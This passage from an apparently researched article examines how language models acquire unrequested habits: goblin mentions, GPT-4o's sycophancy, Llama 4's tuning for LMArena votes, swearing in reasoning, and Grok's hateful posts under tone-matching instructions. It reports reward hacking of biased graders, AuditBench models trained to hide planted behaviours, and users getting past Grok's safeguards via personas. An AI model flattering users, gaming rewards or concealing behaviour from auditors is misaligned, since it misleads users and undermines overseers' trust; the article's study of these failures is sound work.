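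How far the goblins spread depended heavily on the training prompt. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" produced them widely under other prompts, while models trained under some more distinctive prompts produced them mostly under the training prompt itself. The researchers thought this depended on how close a prompt was to the model's default persona, meaning how it behaves with no system prompt. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from that default. Across the four behaviours, prompts that moved it further tended to produce less spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

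A correlation alone can't show whether closeness to the default causes the spread, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. Normally, after training under a playful prompt, the goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points above the average under other prompts. When they first taught the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default, the gap fell to 51.3 points. Doing the same for sycophancy cut the gap much more, from 26 points to 5.6. Closeness to the default therefore seems to matter, but it explains only part of why goblins appear mostly under the prompt used in training.

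These results help explain OpenAI's uneven figures. Much of a habit trained under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should stay confined to that prompt, and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did increase far more under Nerdy than under the default personality. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit with no system prompt before training it under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Roughly the same should happen if model-written goblin answers were separated from the Nerdy prompt and reused in a later model's general fine-tuning data. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues taught the word by imitation and put it in every answer, while OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to answers that only sometimes contained it.

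### An accidental habit in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test methods for finding hidden behaviour. Several of the behaviours are style habits, including constant flattery, self-promotion and a tone that becomes far more upbeat as a conversation goes on. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. In scenarios designed to bring it out, all 56 models displayed it more strongly than the original Llama did. Flattery and self-promotion appeared in nearly every response, while habits tied to a particular context often did not appear in normal conversation.

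The researchers found the most informative habit when they searched their records for unplanned behaviour. Some models kept writing after the end of an answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the conversations they checked, and nearly all of these came from models that had received one type of training against confessions. The researchers traced the habit to a bug in the data for that training, where on average 11.2% of the examples presented a user's message as the answer the model should give.

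The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and retested the worst one with 200 answers to each of 20 prompts. Invented messages had appeared in 66.3% of its answers before the correction. Afterwards the detector flagged 0.6%, which the researchers checked and found to be false alarms. The original Llama and a comparable model without the faulty data never showed the habit. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI offered for the goblins, because the habit disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause and repeated the training. It also shows that a mistake in about a ninth of one dataset can affect most of a model's answers.

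### How far the results apply to deployed models

The rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often a commercial model will do something similar. Planted habits are simpler and usually stronger, because researchers choose a single behaviour and fill a large share of the training data with it. A company's data is far more varied, and most of its example answers don't show the habit. Companies also don't normally give the model documents that describe which oddities are rewarded. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that habits planted by narrow training may also be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

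Real reward models can have odd preferences, however. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Training on such scores could teach a model either habit, even if no document suggested it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested that route by planting the preference in the reward instead of in the model. A language model biased towards certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise scored answers, and its scores were used for reinforcement learning on two datasets. The trained model learned to exploit the word and self-praise biases on both datasets, so its reward kept rising while a score without the bias levelled off or fell. It learned to exploit the format and tone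 biases on only one dataset each. With one bias per run and only two datasets, this is thin evidence that word habits are easier to teach than tone. The result fits Christoph Riedl's suggestion that ChatGPT met a broad request for nerdiness in a narrow way.

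## Jokes, emoji and praise: Llama 4 and GPT-4o in 2025

In the experiments with planted habits, researchers chose which habit to train in. Companies also train models on whatever people approve of, which may include emoji or praise that nobody requested. This caused trouble for two companies in April 2025. Meta had tuned a version of its new Llama 4 model to please human voters, and OpenAI had trained an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

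### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, shows visitors two answers to the same prompt without naming the models that wrote them. Visitors vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Meta used the ranking to advertise Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. Meta's launch post, which Willison quoted, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second on the leaderboard.

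Meta may have optimised the experimental version for human voters by having it give detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting, according to The Decoder. The model also seems to have praised people a great deal. One commenter quoted in the newsletter thezvi had trouble finding an answer that didn't open with "That's a very insightful question!" or something similar. The commenter was replying to someone who had called the answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". These are readers' impressions, not a count, but anyone can check them against the more than 2,000 votes that LMArena published along with the answers.

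Several testers noticed that Maverick performed differently outside LMArena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Meta had probably trained the two versions differently, although it could also have used a different system prompt on LMArena. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. AiNews reported that older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

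LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from model providers, and it changed the policy. Meta described the version as "optimized for conversationality" and said that it often tries out different variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

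A year later, Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had been caught manipulating its published benchmark results. Meta hid less than that implies, since it disclosed the experimental version in the same sentence as the score. But the sentence appeared in an advertisement for a downloadable model, and many readers would have assumed the score belonged to that model.

The general cause is clearer here than in the goblin case. Both sides agree that Meta tuned the model for conversation, and LMArena said the aim was to win human approval. Meta did not explain how it tuned the model, so it's unclear whether Meta asked for praise and neat formatting or the model learned to use them because people preferred answers that contained them.

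### How votes become scores

LMArena gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how people will vote. If model A has the score *a* and model B has the score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = s(*a* − *b*), where s(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. OpenAI used the same formula for InstructGPT's reward model, which scores single answers, whereas LMArena scores whole models. The site finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale borrowed from chess ratings, on which a difference of 1 becomes about 174 points. For example, a model with 1417 points should win about 64% of its votes against a model with 1317.

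The formula contains nothing about why people voted as they did. If they like long answers with many headings, a model that writes them gets a higher score, just as it would for being right more often. LMArena therefore offers a second ranking, called Style Control, which estimates the effect of style separately. In a simple version, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = s(*a* − *b* + *wL* + *vF*).

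Here *L* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *F* is how many more headings, lists and similar elements it has. The weights *w* and *v* measure how much voters reward each of these, and the site estimates the weights and the models' scores together from the votes. This works because the model that usually writes more sometimes gives the shorter answer, and those votes help show how much length mattered.

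Suppose that A wins 67% of its votes against B. The log odds of a win, which are the natural logarithm of 0.67 ÷ 0.33, are then 0.71. Suppose also that A's answers are always 200 words longer and have two more lists or headings, and that the votes on all models give weights of 0.15 per hundred words and 0.10 per list or heading. A's advantage then breaks down as follows:

- total advantage: 0.71
- due to length: 0.15 × 2 = 0.30
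- due to formatting: 0.10 × 2 = 0.20
- left for *a* − *b*: 0.21

If both models wrote in the same style, A would win s(0.21), or about 55%, of the votes. Its lead on the leaderboard would shrink from about 123 points to about 36.

With Style Control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain part of its success, but apparently not most of it. The correction can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may contain more useful information, in which case the correction lowers the model's score too far. The correction also doesn't account for compliments, jokes or a friendly tone. If voters like these, they still raise the model's score and can be mistaken for substance.

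The released version's 32nd place suggests that such uncounted features mattered, although Meta's tuning may also have improved the content of the answers. The released version was fairly capable for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines tests in subjects such as mathematics. This fits the idea that the released version lost votes partly because of its style, though the comparison is rough because the two rankings cover different sets of models.

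### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that Fortune quoted.

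OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday, which it said reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. A year later, it used the same quick fix, a system prompt change, to ban goblins in Codex. With GPT-4o, it could also replace the model because it still had the older version, and the switch took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's 2 May explanation concerns the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The company combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

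A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer and the user-feedback reward favours a flattering one.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User-feedback reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

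Training would make the candid answer more likely with the first pair of weights and the flattering answer more likely with the second, even though the candid answer still gets the higher primary reward. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or say how it combines the signals.

Besides adding the new signal, the update changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thought the combination may have caused the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

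The return to the older model leaves little doubt that the update was responsible, but it doesn't reveal which part of the update caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change and compare them, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they corrected the faulty data in AuditBench. OpenAI reported no such comparison and called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, since people may give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

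OpenAI gave a more detailed account of why it missed the problem. Before launch, the company ran the model on sets of test questions, let a small number of users try it, and had experienced staff chat with it. The test results were good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

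OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The trial with users was also a poor safeguard against it. If training on people's approval makes a model flatter them, a test of whether people approve will probably count the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, even when test results are good. Later models were still released with the goblin problem, perhaps because tests for flattery don't detect it.

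### What reward models favour

Meta and OpenAI did not let outsiders examine their rewards, but researchers can study public reward models directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, the flattering version of an answer about exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" They then checked which version each model scored higher, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

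This is close to the stricter test that OpenAI did not report for the goblins. The researchers also rewrote the plain version, so that a difference in a reward model's scores couldn't simply come from signs that a machine had edited one of the answers.

Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time. Random choices would differ from the majority about half the time, so the models were not much better than chance on these pairs. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people in more than half of cases. They preferred the longer version about 60% of the time and the version with a list nearly 90% of the time.

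The preference for lists came at least partly from people. In a sample of 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn such a mild tendency into a much stronger one. If it always scores the answer with a list higher, it will match the annotators' choice in 65.5% of those pairs, whatever the answers say. That isn't far below the 72% of choices that InstructGPT's reward models predicted correctly.

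The people in the study chose the flattering version only about half of the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But general language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in about 75% to 85% of cases. A developer who replaces human judges with a language model could therefore end up rewarding flattery more.

This finding and OpenAI's view that feedback from users had encouraged sycophancy could both be right. The judges in the study were reading compliments addressed to someone else, about an opinion they might not share. ChatGPT's users were rating compliments to themselves and may well have been easier to please. The study also used only single questions in English, so it can't show how flattery works over a long conversation.

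Researchers had noticed the preference for long answers earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Prasann Singhal and others found that longer answers tended to be preferred in the data used to train reward models. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) explain that the tests used to compare models also favour long answers, so a training method that makes a model more verbose can appear to have improved it.

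Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the five preferences by retraining the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied a lot.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
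| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models moved further from human opinion on lists and flattery because they had not originally favoured these more than people did. Punishing every list, for example, led them to give low scores to lists that readers wanted. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so how much its style would change is unknown. They also did not test emoji or jokes, though they cite earlier work by Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues, which found that reward models often favour emoji too.

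### Readers who like it

The result for lists suggests that some readers do want these features. A list can be easier to scan than a paragraph, and the people in the study chose lists about as often as the reward models did. LMArena's voters evidently liked the experimental Maverick too, regardless of what the commenters thought of it.

A few months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, users complained that GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, was too formal, and in August 2025 the company made it warmer. In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". It said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Still, a user who asks a factual question has not requested either "Good question" or a longer compliment, and the line between a genuine touch and flattery is a matter of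 taste.

By May 2026 OpenAI was cutting back again, advertising ChatGPT's new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as avoiding "gratuitous emojis" and asking fewer unnecessary follow-up questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users still complained that the flattery was as bad as ever, though the journalist's five tests suggested otherwise.

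These reversals make more sense if people want different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published when the company withdrew the update, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. The same person may also want a list when comparing phones and plain prose in a letter of condolence. A reward based on average approval favours whatever style wins most often and can push the model to use it everywhere. Each vote also records a reaction to only one answer, so votes can miss that a compliment that seems pleasant the first time may become tiresome by the hundredth.

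Altman preferred to let users customise the style much more. That would help people who know what they want and can describe it. But it also creates new training rewards that developers can get wrong, as later happened with the Nerdy personality.

### Jokes and swearing

Humour is harder to measure than length or lists, because a program can't easily tell whether a sentence is a joke. In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke and found that it mostly repeated the same 25 or so. This suggests that a model can have a very small stock of jokes, but it doesn't show how often a model jokes without being asked. The evidence of unrequested jokes in the cases here consists mainly of examples that users chose to share, such as the goblins.

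Swearing is easier to count, since a program can search for the words. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models, including both their messages and their reasoning, which is the working text a model writes before it acts or answers. Only 14 models swore, almost entirely in their reasoning. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore most often, in 8.2% of its attempts. The expression it used most was "wtf", which it wrote 1,944 times.

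The swearing appears to be new. All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026, while the 44 older models didn't swear once in 60,949 attempts. Harder tasks alone don't explain the difference, since on the same benchmark MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 attempts and its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, in none of 198. Older models could swear, however. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore about a broken coding challenge.

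Attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Swearing probably doesn't cause the failures, since a difficult task can lead to both. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, said he doesn't fully understand the cause, but he suspects that companies now train models on harder problems, where the models get stuck more often and use the language of frustrated people in their training data. Training that scores only the final answer may also contribute, because it has little direct effect on the style of the reasoning, so a habit could develop there without a reward model penalising it.

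There is much weaker evidence of chat models swearing in replies to users than of them swearing in their reasoning. In August 2026 ChatGPT users began reporting that it swore in ordinary conversations. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a report by Business Insider, describes a recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions. Another user got a suggestion for "big ass kolaches", a kind of pastry. These anecdotes can't show how common the swearing was, because people are more likely to share a reply if it contains swearing.

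ChatGPT may have been copying its users. The woman with the kolaches thought so, since she swears a lot herself. That explanation fits Graham Barlow's experience less well. Barlow, a journalist, was discussing a television series with the model. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he writes that he had said nothing stronger than "God damn" before ChatGPT used the f-word. He enjoyed it, but doubted that everyone would.

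Barlow noticed that OpenAI had updated its Model Spec that week, and suspected that the tone of the conversation had overridden the spec's guideline against swearing. This might explain the swearing in a heated chat about a villain, but not why swearing increased in August 2026, because the 2025 version already allowed such exceptions. A change of model is a more plausible explanation for the increase, since OpenAI gave free users a new default model on 6 August and the reports began around the same time. The company declined to comment on the swearing.

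## Grok in 2025: instructions about tone that changed content

ChatGPT may have picked up some of its swearing by matching its users' tone. In July 2025, an instruction to match users' tone had far worse results with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply in the same thread. Twice in 2025, Grok filled replies with extreme political material, and both times xAI blamed instructions that users had not written and could not see.

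### May: one subject in unrelated answers

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in answers about unrelated subjects. This is the claim that white people in South Africa are the victims of a genocide, which a South African court and experts have rejected, according to CNN's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a user asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a reply about violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. A baseball podcast that asked for another player's statistics got a similar reply, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

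xAI explained itself late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". That person had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to the news site SpaceDaily. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out.

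The explanation comes from the company, but it fits what users saw. The subject appeared suddenly, in answers to unrelated questions, and disappeared within hours. A habit that comes from training, like the goblins, doesn't normally vanish that fast unless the company replaces the model. Grok also wrote to one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. That is weaker evidence, because models can produce false explanations for their behaviour, and a system prompt wouldn't indicate whether anyone had approved the instruction.

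xAI's statement did not quote the instruction. It is therefore unclear whether the text demanded the subject in every reply, or whether Grok took a sentence meant for relevant questions and applied it to baseball.

### July: sixteen hours with the wrong instructions

The July incident began with a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI's statement, which the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the update accidentally added outdated instructions to those Grok followed on X. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the company switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. that day.

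By then Grok had praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Morrow and Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that it had also written graphic descriptions of sexual violence.

The update had added eleven instructions. Some look harmless, such as those to reply in the language of the post and to leave out links. Others told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. When xAI apologised on 12 July, it blamed three of the eleven, and Gold lists the same three:

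- Grok speaks bluntly and doesn't mind offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in its reply.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information already in the post.

xAI said it had identified these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, an investigator removes one part of a system and checks whether the behaviour changes. The company then deleted the whole added set and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. It did not say how many replies it had compared or how much each line contributed. Any one of the three might have been enough to cause the posts, or they might have been harmful only together.

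### How a tone brought opinions with it

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce a thread's existing leanings, including hate speech. The company said the line about tone in particular made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

Tone and opinion are hard to separate for a model that learned both from the same text. People who write in the contemptuous tone of an extremist thread usually hold extremist opinions, so text that matches the tone often contains the opinions too. A model could keep the anger and reject the claim, but agreement is the more common continuation. The other two lines probably had the same effect, since a polite correction wouldn't offend anyone and a neutral restatement of the post would break the rule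 against repetition. This reasoning rests on the wording of the lines, because xAI published no results for each line separately.

The line about tone also gave the thread authority it shouldn't have had. A model normally treats strangers' posts only as material to read, but xAI had instructed Grok to reflect their tone, so Grok was obeying the company when it followed a hateful thread. Musk complained on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but according to xAI's account, much of what Grok was complying with was the company's own instructions.

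Grok seems open to this kind of influence at other times too. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They found that users got past its safeguards by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone, without elaborate technical attacks. The faulty instructions were active for only 16 hours of those seven months, so they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

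Mirroring doesn't explain every post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and KnowTechie reported that the historian Angus Johnston made the same objection with examples. The line about giving offence could account for some of these posts, because it applies whatever the thread is like.

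Another possible cause is an instruction xAI had added to Grok's published prompt on 6 or 7 July. It told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2025), focused on this change because it was the one outsiders could see. xAI removed the line after the posts caused an outcry, but did not include it among the three it blamed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces the edits that followed and shows a similar permission back in the prompt by 12 July. xAI evidently didn't think the permission was the main problem, but it published no test that would rule the permission out as a cause.

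### A named subject and a named manner

In May the instruction was about South Africa, and South Africa turned up in Grok's answers. Anyone who saw a few of them could guess what the instruction was, and a reviewer who read it beforehand could have seen the risk. The lines blamed in July were about how Grok should write, so the content of its replies also depended on the thread. The same line could produce a friendly reply about football in one thread and antisemitism in another.

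This makes an instruction about tone harder to review just by reading it. "Reply to the post just like a human" looks harmless, and in most threads it probably is, but a reviewer has to try it on hostile threads to find the problem. xAI said it normally tests the bot's system prompt against the range of personas found on X, but the July instructions were added by accident, so they presumably did not go through that test.

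Neumann and colleagues warn that users can easily mistake the effects of either kind of instruction for a trait of the model. People reading Grok's replies in May or July could not tell whether a view came from training or from a sentence added to its instructions that morning.

### Separating the prompt from the training

An investigator with access to the system prompt can remove one line at a time, ask the model the same questions again, and count how many answers change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses this method to test whether models can tell which part of a prompt affects their answers most. One example is a word problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle, with one instruction to convert the units and another to report a number smaller than the calculated one. With the full prompt, the model answered "1" in all five tries.

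| Part removed | Five answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and speed of the workers | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to report a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The instruction to convert the units clearly mattered. But the first row shows that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the missing part was irrelevant. Without the puzzle's size and the workers' speed, the model had nothing to calculate, yet it still answered 1 in four of the five tries because it fell back on small, generic numbers.

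Overlap between lines can also hide an effect. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a long description of a person and, in 16 cases, replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant to a question with neutral filler of the same length. It found no clear effect, possibly because other sentences described the same behaviour. Grok's eleven instructions also overlapped. One described it as "maximally based", slang for being unafraid to offend, and another expressed the same idea in plain words. If either line alone was enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one would change little, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing lines in pairs would reveal this, but eleven lines make 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations, so investigators have to choose which groups to test.

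Chance is a further complication, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Beyond Recall* attributes some of the differences it reports to this variation. If a thread draws a hateful reply 30% of the time, a single rerun without the suspect line has a 70% chance of producing a reply that isn't hateful, even if the line has no effect. The investigator therefore needs many replies to the unchanged prompt, to see how much they vary, and many to the prompt without the line.

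The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the newspaper's comparison of Grok's answers under different system prompts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

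By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Those that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion. Some of the movement could be ordinary variation between runs, but the mixed result suggests that a general instruction to be politically incorrect or to distrust the media can change answers in ways its writer didn't intend.

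The Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without these prompts. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant in the public version. The test doesn't show what caused the antisemitic posts, which Grok wrote in live threads and under instructions that were not in the published prompts. The software developer Simon Willison searched the published prompts' history for the line about offending people and did not find it.

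xAI is still more open than most of its competitors. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly publishing the full text of Grok's prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. But published text helps an investigator only if it matches what the model actually reads. Outsiders may be able to detect a mismatch from the answers alone. The researchers behind *Don't Change My View* (2025) developed a method for detecting a changed system prompt in this way, and tried it on Grok 4's published prompt and a copy they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that it works on long, real prompts, although they tested only one such change. Detecting a change also doesn't reveal which words caused it.

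### What training had left in the model

xAI stressed that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model". As an account of what changed that night, this is plausible. Training data changes gradually, and Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that a drift towards hateful data wouldn't explain such a sudden shift after a single update. But a prompt can only bring out what a model is already able and inclined to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, since developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Grok's training also included posts from X, as Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact.

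The prompt and the training can both be causes, and giving the same instructions to a different model would help show how much each contributed. Suppose that, on a set of hostile threads, Grok wrote hateful replies 30% of the time with the three lines and 1% of the time without them, while another company's model did so 2% of the time with them and 1% without. The prompt would be a cause because deleting the lines would fix Grok, and Grok's training would also be a cause because the same lines did little harm in the other model. xAI reported no such comparison. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). This suggests that deleting the July instructions had not removed the underlying weakness.

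Also in July 2025, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contentious topics. Nothing in its published system prompt told it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said, in an explanation Willison quoted, that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Like OpenAI's ban on creatures in Codex, the new line countered the model's tendency without retraining it.

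## Em dashes and stock phrases after users ask for them to stop

ChatGPT users have also told the model to stop using em dashes, the long dashes (—) that many readers came to treat as a sign of machine-written text. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that this suspicion has angered the dash's defenders and fans of Emily Dickinson, a 19th-century poet who used it often. For a long time, ChatGPT ignored the instruction and kept using em dashes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*.

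In November 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when people use their custom instructions (the saved preferences it applies to every conversation) to ban em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win". OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1, which it promoted as better at following instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that the default had not changed, so anyone who didn't add the instruction would see as many em dashes as before.

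Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained an em dash. These examples are weak evidence of how often the instruction failed, because users for whom the instruction worked had little reason to post, and the em dash in the apology may have been a joke.

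### How often models break the ban

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested how four models respond to a ban on em dashes. Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics in three conditions. The first gave no style instructions. The second asked for flowing prose without markdown, the code that chat models use for headings, lists and bold type. The third repeated that request and added "Do not use em dashes." The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

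| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1, the older of the two OpenAI models, still used almost four em dashes per 1,000 words when told to use none. That is more than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people. The two newest models used none. Claude Opus 4.6 had already dropped nearly all its em dashes in the second condition, where the instruction didn't mention them.

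These results fit Altman's claim that OpenAI's models had improved, but they don't test it directly. Freeburg did not test GPT-5.1, and the ban was in the same message as the request, where it may be easier to follow than a preference saved months earlier. The samples were also small. If one essay in ten contained a forbidden dash, about a third of ten-essay samples would contain none.

### Why a ban can fail

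A ban on em dashes applies at every token of an answer, while an instruction such as "end with a question" applies at only one point. Suppose an answer has 30 places where an em dash would fit, and the model slips at 1% of them. The chance that the answer has no em dashes is then 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With 150 such places, it falls to 22%. A model that almost always follows the ban at each place can therefore still break it in most long answers.

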